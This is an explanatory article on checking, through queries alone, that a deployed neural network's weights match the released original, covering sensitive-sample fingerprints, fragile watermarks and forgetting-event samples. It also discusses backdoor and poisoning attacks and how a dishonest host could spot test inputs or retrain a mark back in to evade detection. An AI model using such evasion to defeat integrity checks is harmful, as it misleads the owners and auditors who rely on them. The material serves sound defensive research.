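# Verifying that a pre-trained model is unaltered without its training data or training process

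## What the verifier is trying to establish and what it can see

A neural network consists of a fixed program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine every answer the network gives. Model integrity verification means checking that the weights now in use are the ones the model's maker released. It became a distinct research subject around 2018, when cloud companies were already selling services that ran customers' trained models.

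A firm that has adapted an open language model to its own trade may want another company to run it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now supports OpenAI GPT OSS models* (2025), customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can import their own weights for two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and leave the servers to Amazon. In the procedure described in AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, the firm uploads its weight files to Amazon's storage, starts an import job, then sends prompts through an interface and reads the responses. The firm still holds the files it uploaded, which are the original model, but it can reach the copy on Amazon's machines, the deployed model, only through queries. The verifier is anyone who wants to know whether the two still match, whether the owner, a customer or an auditor.

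### Where the weights can change

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes several ways a model can be tampered with, meaning that its weights are changed without authorisation. An attacker can exploit a weak network protocol to alter the model on its way to the host, or a flaw in the host's storage to alter it after it arrives. The host can also alter the model to save money. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) adds an earlier point of attack, where a user downloads a pre-trained model that somebody has already altered, adapts it, and deploys it with the alteration still in place.

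Most of the alterations are ordinary engineering operations. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples and shifts many weights slightly. Attackers use it to install a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger. In an example from He and colleagues, a face-recognition model labels anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses as "A. J. Buckley" and labels everyone else correctly. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Both make a model cheaper to host, which gives a dishonest host a reason to use them. He and colleagues cite earlier work that compressed an image classifier 49-fold with a 0.33% loss in accuracy. The verifier learns little by asking the host for a hash (a short checksum) of the model file, because a dishonest host can hash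 the original and serve a different model.

### What one query reveals

The last layer of a classifier produces a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A verifier with white-box access can read the model's weights. One with grey-box access sees the output probabilities, and one with black-box access sees only the final text or top-1 label, which is the class with the highest probability.

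A label doesn't show how close the model was to choosing another class. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same label as 0.99 and 0.01, but a slight change in the weights may reverse the first pair and will almost never reverse the second. The decision boundary is the set of inputs on which the top two or more classes tie. Tampering moves that boundary a little, so inputs close to it can cross it and get a new label. Entropy, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures how evenly the probability is spread. An even split between two classes gives 1 bit, while a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives about 0.08. High entropy is therefore a rough sign that an input is near a boundary.

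Language models fit the same description if each class is a token (a word or piece of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The host's software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, divides each z in the formula by T. With two tokens scored 2 and 1, the first comes up 73% of the time at T = 1 and 99.995% of the time at T = 0.1. An exact tie stays at 50–50 however low the temperature goes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on this difference. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which the top tokens tie or nearly tie.

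The verifier could learn more from probabilities, but most language model hosts do not provide them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried the services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the services they could reach returned log probabilities on request.

### Why test accuracy misses the change

Comparing a deployed model's score on a standard test with the original's can miss alterations. A well-made backdoor doesn't lower the score, because the test contains no triggers. Compression can leave the score nearly unchanged because the answers it makes wrong are offset by others it makes right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) documented this by applying six quantization schemes to language models and comparing their answers with those of the 16-bit originals on seven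 benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance between right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes by the gap in probability between the best and second-best options. Answers change mostly where the gap is small, and gaps are smaller where the model is wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more often, which offsets the fact that they can change to another wrong option. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model under one 4-bit scheme, 13.2% of the wrong answers on the MMLU knowledge test changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

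Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in newer models. A 4-bit version of LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 32.1% on MMLU, the same as the original, though 2.94% of its answers had flipped, about 45 out of 1,530. Guessing may explain some of these flips, since 32.1% is not far above chance, but answers also flipped on PIQA, a test of physical common sense where the model did better. There, the original scored 77.3% and the 4-bit version 77.2%, and 4.08% of answers flipped.

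A verifier does better to compare the deployed model's answers with the original model's than with the correct answers. The flip rate is the share of answers that differ between the two models. This rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues leave out of their headline figures. Including these changes would raise their MMLU count by 43%.

### How many inputs a test needs

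Suppose tampering changes the label of each test input with probability p, independently of the others. All k inputs keep their labels with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of seeing at least one change is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, five inputs detect the tampering 4.9% of the time, a hundred detect it 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 299. With p = 0.5, five inputs detect it 96.9% of the time and seven detect it 99.2% of the time. Most research in this field aims to raise p.

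*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 270 image classifiers altered by fine-tuning, backdoors, quantization, pruning and other means. The tests compared ordinary images with inputs crafted by five published methods. The predicted label flipped 7.1% of the time on ordinary images and between 13% and 49% of the time on crafted inputs, depending on the method. At those rates, the formula gives a 95% chance of detection with 41 ordinary images, 22 inputs from the weakest method, or 5 from the strongest.

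Those rates are averages over many alterations, so they can make a test look more reliable than it is. If half of all alterations flipped 14% of ordinary images and the other half flipped none, the average would still be 7%, but no number of ordinary images would reveal more than half of the alterations.

The formula also assumes that inputs miss a change independently of one another, which is roughly true when the verifier draws them at random from a large pool. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 conference version of He, Zhang and Lee's work, reports how many ordinary images were needed to detect a compressed classifier. It took 126 images to reduce the chance of a miss to one in a hundred, 189 for one in a thousand, and 252 for one in ten thousand. Each tenfold reduction took 63 more images, as the formula predicts for p of about 3.6%. Crafted inputs may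 not be independent. If several of them leave the same neurons idle, none will detect a change to the weights attached to those neurons. He, Zhang and Lee chose their crafted images to activate different neurons, which made two images together miss less often than independence predicts. Against the same kind of tampering, one image missed 48.9% of the time and two missed 15.6%, compared with the 23.9% expected under independence.

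A verifier can miss tampering or raise a false alarm by reporting tampering when the weights are intact. He et al. had no false alarms because their classifiers always returned the same output for the same input. Hosted language models can return different outputs for the same input. When Chauvin et al. sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages. This variation is separate from the random sampling of tokens. It can arise because other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different processors.

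Small per-query error rates accumulate by the same formula. If noise alone changes one answer in a thousand, a test that flags a model after a single mismatch will wrongly flag an unaltered model 26% of the time with 299 inputs and 0.5% of the time with five. Five inputs near a boundary are likely to be noisier than that, so the real advantage is smaller. The usual remedy is to require several mismatches. Hoque and colleagues use the binomial distribution to calculate how many queries will yield at least m mismatches with a chosen probability. They need 221 ordinary images to get at least ten mismatches with 95% probability.

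A verifier can correctly detect a change in a model's behavior even when the weights are unaltered. In three incidents in 2025, somebody deployed a modified system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a user's text, to the version of Grok on the social network X. In the same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Chauvin and colleagues cite both as reasons to monitor, and a customer would want to know of either, but queries alone will not distinguish them from a change of weights.

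### Access to build the test and access to run it

Papers often call a method "black-box" without specifying which stage they mean. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) separates building the test from running it, and considers whether each stage requires access to the model's internals. A method can be white-box in one stage and black-box in the other. For example, the method of He and colleagues uses the original model's weights to compute the test inputs, then needs only labels from the deployed model.

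The table divides the building stage more finely because an outsider may have the weights but lack the training set or the training log (the record of how the model's answers changed during training). Each entry shows the least access the method needs.

| Building the test needs | Running it needs the weights | Running it needs probabilities | Running it needs labels or text only |
|---|---|---|---|
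| Training log | | | Training examples that the model repeatedly learned and forgot |
| Training set | | | Fragile watermark: a pattern that further training puts into the model and that later changes break |
| Weights | Checksum hidden among the weights | | Inputs computed for sensitivity, from He and colleagues |
| Probabilities | | Log-probability tracking, from Chauvin and colleagues | Images adjusted until the class probabilities even out, from Yin and colleagues |
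| Labels or text only | | | Border inputs, from Chauvin and colleagues |

The lower left is empty because Gao and colleagues found no method that builds its test from outside the model and then needs the weights to run it. There is little need for one, because a verifier who can read the deployed weights and has an unaltered copy can compare the two directly. The entry for Yin and colleagues needs a qualification because their calculation uses only predicted probabilities but starts from images in the training set.

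The table's two axes leave out whether the verifier has a trusted reference, meaning an untampered copy of the model or answers recorded from one. The firm in the Bedrock case has its own files as a reference. A customer who first queries a service in March has only the March answers, so a test built on them can reveal only changes made since then.

### Integrity, ownership and what makes a good test

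Integrity tests developed alongside watermarks, which researchers have put into models since 2017 so that owners can recognise stolen copies. The two have nearly opposite aims. A thief will fine-tune, prune or compress the copy, so a watermark has to survive those changes, whereas an integrity test has to detect them. If somebody fine-tunes a model and 90 of its 100 stored test answers stay the same, an owner pursuing a thief has a strong match, but a verifier has evidence of tampering in the ten that changed. Gao and colleagues also describe an intermediate, "semi-fragile" design, meant to tolerate pruning and quantization but react to backdoors. It suits an owner who has allowed the host to compress the model, but not one who has paid for the full version.

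Yin and colleagues adopted the five requirements for a good integrity test that He and colleagues had set four years earlier. The test must be effective, detecting even subtle changes in the weights. It must be efficient, because hosts charge by the query and a burst of odd traffic draws attention. It must work with only black-box access to the deployed model, though the verifier may use more access when building the test. Its inputs must be hard to distinguish from normal ones, since a host that recognises them can answer them from a saved copy of the original and serve the altered model to everyone else. This requirement is in tension with the first, because Hoque and colleagues prove that the more sensitive test inputs are than ordinary ones, the more reliably a host can tell the two apart. Finally, the method must be general, independent of the model, the training data and the kind of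 attack, because the verifier does not know in advance what an attacker will do. Experiments had done little to test generality by 2024, when Gao and colleagues found that existing work dealt mainly with image classifiers.

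## 2018 to 2021: test inputs computed from the weights or trained into the model

The first two solutions came from work on image classifiers. He et al. searched for images whose labels would change if the model's weights changed. Such a set is called a fingerprint, meaning test inputs computed for an existing model without changing it. In *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, Zhu, Wei et al. (2021) instead trained the model to give chosen answers to chosen images, and made those answers fragile enough that further training would change them. The result is a fragile watermark, and the stored images and their answers are its trigger set.

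### How far an output moves when the weights move

Write f(W, x) for the probabilities that a classifier with weights W assigns to its classes when it sees image x. Tampering adds some change Δw to the weights. The verifier would like the image for which f(W + Δw, x) differs most from f(W, x), but doesn't know Δw. For small changes, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new probability of class i:

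f_i(W + Δw, x) ≈ f_i(W, x) + g_i · Δw, where g_i = ∂f_i(W, x)/∂W

The gradient g_i is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the probability changes as that weight changes. He and colleagues define the sensitivity of an image as the squared length of this gradient, summed over the classes:

S(x) = Σ_i ‖∂f_i(W, x)/∂W‖²

Δw no longer appears, so the verifier can calculate S without guessing what an attacker will do. S is only a guide, because a weight change perpendicular to the gradient does not change the output to first order, however large the gradient is. If tampering resembles random noise of the same typical size σ in every weight, though, the expected squared change in the probability of class i is σ²‖g_i‖², and the outputs for images with a larger S do change more on average.

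### A classifier with two weights

Take an image of two pixels with brightnesses x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a classifier that computes the score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −3. It gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and class B the rest, so it answers A whenever the first pixel is the brighter one. The slope of p is p(1 − p)x₁ with respect to w₁ and p(1 − p)x₂ with respect to w₂. Class B has the same slopes with the signs reversed. Squaring and adding all four gives

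S = 2[p(1 − p)]²(x₁² + x₂²)

The term in p is largest on the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, and the last term increases with brightness. Suppose an attacker lowers w₁ from 3 to 2.95.

| Image (x₁, x₂) | Score before | p before | S | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | 2.40 | 0.917 | 0.0095 | 2.355 |
| (0.20, 0.19) | 0.03 | 0.507 | 0.0095 | 0.020 |
| (1.00, 0.99) | 0.03 | 0.507 | 0.247 | −0.020 |

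Only the image (1.00, 0.99) gets a new label. The image (0.90, 0.10) is too far from the boundary. The image (0.20, 0.19) is as close to the boundary as (1.00, 0.99), but it is so dim that the change in w₁ barely alters its score.

Even in this example, one good image isn't enough. If the attacker raises w₁ to 3.05, the score of (1.00, 0.99) rises to 0.08 and its label stays A. The mirror image, (0.99, 1.00), reveals that change because its score rises from −0.03 to about 0.02, which changes its label. An image whose first pixel is black cannot reveal any change to w₁, because it multiplies w₁ by zero. If the attacker sets the weights to 2.95 and −2.95, every score shrinks by the same factor, so no image's label changes. A verifier with black-box access could not detect that change, but one with grey-box access could see it in the probabilities.

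The last layer of a deep network works like this small classifier, except that its inputs are the outputs of the neurons below it instead of pixels. He and colleagues calculated S for the weights of that layer only, reasoning that all the attacks they knew of changed it and that the output is most sensitive to it. An image with a high S therefore leaves the classifier undecided while strongly activating the neurons that feed the last layer.

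### Keeping the images natural

An image that maximised S without restriction might look like nothing a customer would send, and the host could pick it out. He and colleagues therefore solve a constrained problem:

maximise S(x), subject to 0 ≤ every pixel of x ≤ 255 and ‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε

v₀ is an ordinary photograph, and ε is the largest departure from it that the verifier accepts. The search starts at v₀. At each step, it calculates how S changes with each pixel, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises S, and resets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. It stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image has moved too far from v₀. Building the test requires white-box access to the original model because the verifier differentiates the model with respect to its weights to get S, then differentiates S with respect to the pixels. Each image took 3.2 seconds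 on average with one graphics card.

As the search raised the sensitivity S, the test images looked less like the original photographs, and the finished face images had mild artefacts. For a single-layer face recogniser, He and colleagues noticed that the images came out brighter than the originals, with many pixels at the maximum of 255. This is expected from the formula for the two-weight classifier, where S grows with the square of the brightness. They also tried making test images with less computation, by adding random noise to a photograph, rotating it or distorting it. These images detected more tampering than untouched photographs did, but they detected less than the computed images and looked less natural.

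### Choosing images that activate different neurons

Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. When a neuron outputs zero, a small change to the weights that multiply its output has no effect, just as a black pixel hid changes to w₁.

To keep their test images from all missing the same weights, He and colleagues generate a pool of candidates, 500 in the 2019 experiments, and record which neurons each one activates. They pick the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered, until they have as many images as they want. This greedy procedure approximates the best possible set, which is computationally hard to find. In one example from the face recogniser, ten selected images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. The other 800 stayed inactive on all ten images, which left some weights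 uncovered.

### What the sensitive images detected

The main experiments covered four alterations of three classifiers. One put a backdoor into a 16-layer face recogniser by retraining selected neurons. Two retrained a seven-layer traffic-sign classifier on poisoned data, one to make it misread stop signs as any other sign and the other to make it misread them as a 100 km/h speed limit. The last reduced the weights of a seven-layer photo classifier from 32 bits to 8 and retrained it to keep its accuracy at 86.9%, compared with 87.6% for the original. The table shows how often He and colleagues missed each alteration because every test image kept its top-1 label.

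| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression from 32 bits to 8 | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Reducing the miss rate to one in ten thousand took 38 ordinary photographs for the backdoor and 166 for the alteration that made the model misread stop signs as any other sign, while three computed images were enough in both cases. When the host returned its top three labels in order instead of only the top one, a single computed image detected all four alterations every time.

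Compression was the hardest alteration to detect, and the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The 0.04% miss rate for eight images comes from 10,000 repetitions. In a longer run of a hundred million, it took eight images to bring the miss rate down to 1% and 18 to bring it down to 0.1%. Eighteen is still about a tenth of the 189 photographs needed for the same reliability, but it is more than the "fewer than ten" in the paper's main claim.

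The repetitions vary the choice of test images, but the paper describes only one altered model for each kind of attack. A miss rate of 0.01% therefore shows how rarely the chosen images fail to detect that alteration, not how many other alterations would go undetected. He and colleagues partly addressed this in the 2018 version by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to randomly chosen weights of the single-layer face recogniser. They detected more than 95% of the changes when only 1% of the weights were affected. Noise of that size is probably large compared with the weights themselves, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect small changes.

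An attacker who knows the method might also compute sensitive images, then train the altered model to answer them as the original does. When He and colleagues tried this on the traffic-sign classifier, the alteration became easier to detect with the verifier's own images because the extra training moved the weights further from the original. With one test image, the miss rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for stop signs misread as any other sign, and from 2.20% to 0.02% for those misread as a speed limit. The experiment assumes that the attacker doesn't have the verifier's images, which is reasonable as long as the verifier starts from photographs of its own choosing and keeps them private.

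To create the test images, the customer in this scheme needs the original model, which checking a hash would also require, and must be able to compute gradients through it. The customer also needs some natural images to start from, but these don't have to come from the training set, and no record of the training process is needed. Running the test requires only the model's output labels, so an owner could give the images and expected answers to a customer who has never seen the weights. An authorised update breaks the fingerprint just as an attack does, so the owner has to compute a new one after each update.

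### Marks hidden among the weights

A verifier who can read the deployed weights can instead check them against a hash hidden in the model. Guan, Feng and colleagues first presented such a scheme in 2020, and describe it in *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication* (2021). They choose the parts of a layer whose output varies least from image to image, because small changes there do little harm, and take two digits from each weight. They find the most common two-digit value, say 23, and add one to all larger values so that 24 is unused. Each 23 can then store one bit, by staying at 23 for a 0 or changing to 24 for a 1. The recipient reads the bits, reverses the shifts to recover the original weights exactly, hashes them and compares the result with the hidden hash. Embedding the hash changed the accuracy of five image classifiers by at most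 0.6 percentage points, and restoring the weights undoes that change.

A single hash shows that something changed but not where. *NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) presents a mark designed for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. According to Gao and colleagues, it divides the weights into blocks and hides a digest of each block in the coefficients of a mathematical transform, so a mismatch shows which block was altered. It misses some alterations, which is a serious weakness when the verifier has the weights and could use an ordinary hash. Neither scheme helps the firm whose model runs on Amazon's machines, because the firm can't read the weights there.

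### Training a watermark to break

Zhu and colleagues wanted a mark that a verifier could check from labels alone. They were considering cases where one of the people training the model, or someone who handles it between the trainer and the customer, might poison it.

The trainer starts from a finished classifier and a secret key. The key determines a set of pseudo-random trigger images. Regardless of what it shows, image number i gets the label i mod C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, image 9 gets label 9 and image 10 gets label 0.

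Teaching a classifier these labels is easy. Owners who want to recognise stolen copies do the same thing, and their marks survive fine-tuning because the classifier becomes confident about its triggers. Zhu and colleagues needed it to be right but barely so, and got there by alternating between two stages of training. In one stage the classifier trains on the triggers together with ordinary images, a random tenth of the original training set, using the standard classification loss:

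L_cla = −Σ_j y_j log(p_j)

Here y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the loss falls as the probability of the correct class rises. In the other stage the classifier sees only the triggers, and the loss has an extra term:

L_var = L_cla + α · Var(P)

Var(P) is the variance of the class probabilities, which is zero when all classes are equally likely and greatest when one class has all the probability. Suppose there are ten classes and α is 100. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 1 has a classification loss of 0 and a variance of 0.09, so its total loss is 0 + 100 × 0.09 = 9. If it gives the correct label 0.19 and each of the others 0.09, its classification loss is 1.66 and its variance is 0.0009, so its total loss is 1.66 + 100 × 0.0009 = 1.75. Training therefore favours a nearly even split in which the correct label is slightly more probable than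 the others. The trainer alternates the stages until the classifier labels every trigger correctly and its accuracy on ordinary images reaches a chosen target.

Zhu and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the features the network extracts from each image. Triggers trained with only the first stage fell within the clusters of ordinary images, while those trained with both stages lay closer to the boundaries between classes.

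To check a deployed model, the verifier sends it the triggers and compares its labels with the preset ones. Any wrong label counts as evidence of tampering. Zhu and colleagues also count the triggers assigned to each class and calculate how much the variance of those counts has grown. The preset labels spread the triggers as evenly as possible, so the variance cannot fall below its starting value. It can stay the same after tampering if two triggers exchange labels, so it detects tampering less reliably than a count of wrong labels. It is more useful as a rough measure of severity, since it rose much more after training on poisoned data than after training on ordinary data.

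### How well the watermark worked, and what it cost

Zhu and colleagues tested an 18-layer network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a 50-layer network on the larger pictures of Caltech101. They fine-tuned the marked classifiers on five sets of data: the original training images, new images of the same kind, a set with some false labels, and two poisoned sets that installed a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned sets contained only 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, and the backdoor's trigger was a black-and-white square three pixels wide in the corner. Accuracy on the watermark's trigger set fell with all five sets, and fell fastest with the poisoned ones. It fell much less for watermarks made with the first stage alone.

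The paper tests only fine-tuning, not quantization or pruning. A small margin between classes should make the triggers react to those as well, but it is not known how small a change they would detect.

Zhu and colleagues report that marking a classifier lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 percentage points, and some marked classifiers did slightly better than the originals. On Caltech101, the unmarked network scored 94.46% and the marked ones between 94.23% and 94.49%. Retraining with fewer ordinary images is quicker but lowers accuracy more. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) observe in *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* that methods of detecting malicious fine-tuning usually make the protected model perform worse.

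A host that screened its traffic could also recognise the test, because the pseudo-random trigger images do not resemble photographs. He and colleagues use slightly altered photographs, which are harder to spot.

### Extending trigger training to networks that output images

A classifier can only signal tampering by changing a label. A network that reconstructs, cleans up or segments images returns a value for every pixel, and its owner can make the signal a picture. Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, trained networks to reproduce ordinary images faithfully but to return a solid green block whenever the input had a small purple patch in its top left corner. The loss adds two mean squared errors:

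L = MSE(ordinary image, its reconstruction) + α · MSE(green block, output for the patched image)

The verifier sends a patched image and calculates the correlation between the output and the green block, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no resemblance. A correlation below 0.95 means the mark is broken. Robinette and colleagues marked seven network designs on each of three image collections. Before any alteration, the correlation was at least 0.998 in all 21 cases. After one pass of fine-tuning, it was within 0.05 of zero in 18 cases and at most 0.55 in the other three. Two robust watermarks, included for comparison, stayed at 1.0 throughout.

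The results depended on which mark the network had to output. With a coloured patch instead of a full block, the correlation after tampering was between 0.53 and 0.88, below the threshold but much closer to it. With a photograph of a flower, four of the seven designs failed even before tampering, because they discard fine detail and could not reproduce the picture well enough to pass.

The same approach worked for segmentation, where the network labels each pixel. Networks trained on 311 images of the retina learned to outline the optic disc, and to add a white patch to the outline whenever the trigger was present. Accuracy at the medical task was the same with and without the mark. Fine-tuning broke the mark in all seven designs, though in one the correlation had fallen only to 0.73 after the first pass.

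This loss has no term designed to make the mark fragile, as the variance term of Zhu and colleagues is. The evidence for fragility therefore comes only from the alterations tested, which were fine-tuning for one or five passes and overwriting the mark with a different one. Lighter changes such as quantization might leave the green block intact. The paper also acknowledges a weakness of trigger training in general, which is that an attacker who knows the trigger and the expected response can alter the model and then train the mark back in. Guessing the trigger is harder. Patches of five other colours in the correct corner, and purple patches in four other places, failed to produce the block.

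### What a later recipient can use

A company that downloads a large pre-trained model has the weights, so it can in principle compute sensitive inputs for it. The search method would have to change for a language model, because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. A customer who can use the model only through an interface cannot compute such inputs, because they do not have access to its gradients.

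In trigger training, the trainer mixes ordinary training images with the triggers to preserve accuracy, but the makers of large models seldom release their training data. A customer of a hosted model also has no right to retrain it. A company with its own copy may be free to retrain it, but the new weights will no longer match the maker's release or any hash the maker published. Without the training data, a verifier also can't build a test set from examples that the model repeatedly learned and forgot, which would require a record of the training run as well.

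Even a recipient with the weights, the data and permission to retrain can only protect the copy it received. If somebody installed a backdoor before the download, a fingerprint or watermark made afterwards uses the backdoored model as its reference, so the check will report tampering if anyone removes the backdoor.

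## Fragile training samples and why they cannot be collected for large pre-trained models

Some training examples are fragile without any search or extra training, so a slight change to the model's weights is likely to change the label it gives them. During training, a network classifies certain examples correctly, then incorrectly, then correctly again. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) called each change from correct to incorrect a forgetting event and counted these events to find which examples a network could do without. Yin and colleagues later pointed out that often-forgotten examples would suit an integrity test, but that outsiders can rarely collect them for a large pre-trained model.

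### Counting forgetting events

A training program shows the network a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that batch, and moves on to the next. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. To catch every forgetting event, the program would have to test every example after every adjustment, which is far too slow. Toneva and colleagues test an example only when it comes up in a batch, just before the adjustment:

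1. Set each example's previous result to "wrong" and its count to zero.
2. Draw a batch and note whether the network classifies each example in it correctly.
3. If an example's previous result was "right" and the new one is "wrong", add one to its count.
4. Store the new results, adjust the weights, and draw the next batch.

The count is a lower bound, because the network may forget an example and relearn it between two visits. A log for three images over six epochs might look like this:

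| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane in a clear sky | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| Truck on a brown background | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 2 |
| Frog with the false label "ship" | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The plane is "unforgettable", meaning that the network learned it and never got it wrong again. The frog also has a forgetting count of zero, but only because the network never learned its assigned label. Toneva and colleagues put never-learned examples at the top of their ranking, as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. A verifier should leave these examples out, since the network may have answered "frog" with complete confidence every time it saw the image.

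In their main experiment, Toneva and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The same 15,628 images (31.3%) were unforgettable in all five runs, which used different random seeds. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, an easier task, the share was 91.7%. The average correlation between the forgetting counts from two runs was 0.892, so the counts depend mostly on the images rather than on chance. When Toneva and colleagues replaced the real weight adjustments with shuffled ones of similar size, the network forgot most images less than once on average, and none more than twice.

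### Why they look like a free trigger set

Training and tampering both change the weights, so an image whose predicted label kept changing during training may well get a different label again when an attacker fine-tunes the model. In a similar experiment, Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, then trained a classifier on the two groups alternately, for 20 epochs at a time. Training on the never-forgotten images made the classifier lose much of what it had learned about the forgotten ones, but training on the forgotten images did little harm to what it had learned about the others. The classifier was still learning from a small set of images, though, so the result may not carry over to a finished model.

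Yin and colleagues trained a classifier themselves and recorded its confidence on each image. The classifier spread its probability more evenly over the classes for hard-to-learn images, which suggests that these images lie near the decision boundary. A host would struggle to pick them out because they are real photographs. Somebody with the training log could make a trigger set by sorting the log, without calculating gradients or retraining the model.

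How often an image is forgotten is only loosely linked to how close it lies to the decision boundary. Toneva and colleagues measured the margin of each mistake, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The more often the network forgot an image, the more negative its average margin was at those moments, with a rank correlation of −0.74. Often-forgotten images therefore swing well past the boundary. They may still be useful, because a large swing shows that the output is sensitive to the weights, but it doesn't show where the image ends up when training stops.

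Most of the information in the forgetting count also comes from early in training. The step size was cut by a factor of five at epochs 60, 120 and 160, so it ended 125 times smaller than it began. The ranking of images had nearly settled by epoch 75. The network could have forgotten an image ten times by then and still classify it correctly by a wide margin at epoch 200.

A verifier could discard such images by keeping only those for which the finished model gives its top two classes similar probabilities. But it could screen any large collection of photographs the same way, without a training log. Yin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary images, random noise and an earlier method, but did not measure how well naturally forgotten images detect tampering.

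### What an outsider lacks

Yin and colleagues call collecting fragile training samples "impractical" because outsiders rarely have access to the training process of a large pre-trained model. They can lack access in several ways, some of which are easier to work around than others.

Storage size does not explain why the log is missing. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 images over 200 epochs give 10 million entries, or 1.25 megabytes at one bit each. A language model's log would have one entry for each next-token prediction. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, for which the log would need 741 gigabytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, so that log would need 4.1 terabytes and have 3.3 million times as many entries as the one for CIFAR-10.

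The makers already store larger files than these. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the Olmo 3 pre-training text at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token, so a log of one bit per token would add about 3%. Training already computes a probability for every token, and checking whether the correct one ranked first takes little extra computation. A maker could keep the log and give customers a list of fragile samples with the final model's answers. It would have to share the list privately so that the host could not recognise the test inputs.

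Outsiders usually lack the training set as well. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company also released a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that it did not release the training datasets. Anyone who downloads the model can run it on any text but can't look up which texts it was trained on.

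Large models also learn mostly from unlabelled data. An image model trained to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph has no classes, so its answers can't be right or wrong, and it can't have forgetting events until somebody adds a classifier. This is less of a problem for language models, because the next token in the text serves as the label, but that label misses some changes. If the text continues "The weather today is" with "mild", and the model's top choice moves from "sunny" to "cold", the procedure would count no forgetting event because both answers are wrong, even though this is the kind of change the verifier is looking for. Counting every change in the model's top choice would fix this and would need no labels.

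### Texts that the model sees once

A forgetting event requires at least two visits to the same sample, but many language models see most of their text only once. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* that before 2024, most language models trained for a single epoch. For example, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that the Pythia models, released in 2023, trained on about 300 billion tokens. This was just under one epoch of their original dataset, so no text was repeated, or about one and a half epochs of a deduplicated version. About half the text in the deduplicated version appeared twice, which allows at most one forgetting event per sample.

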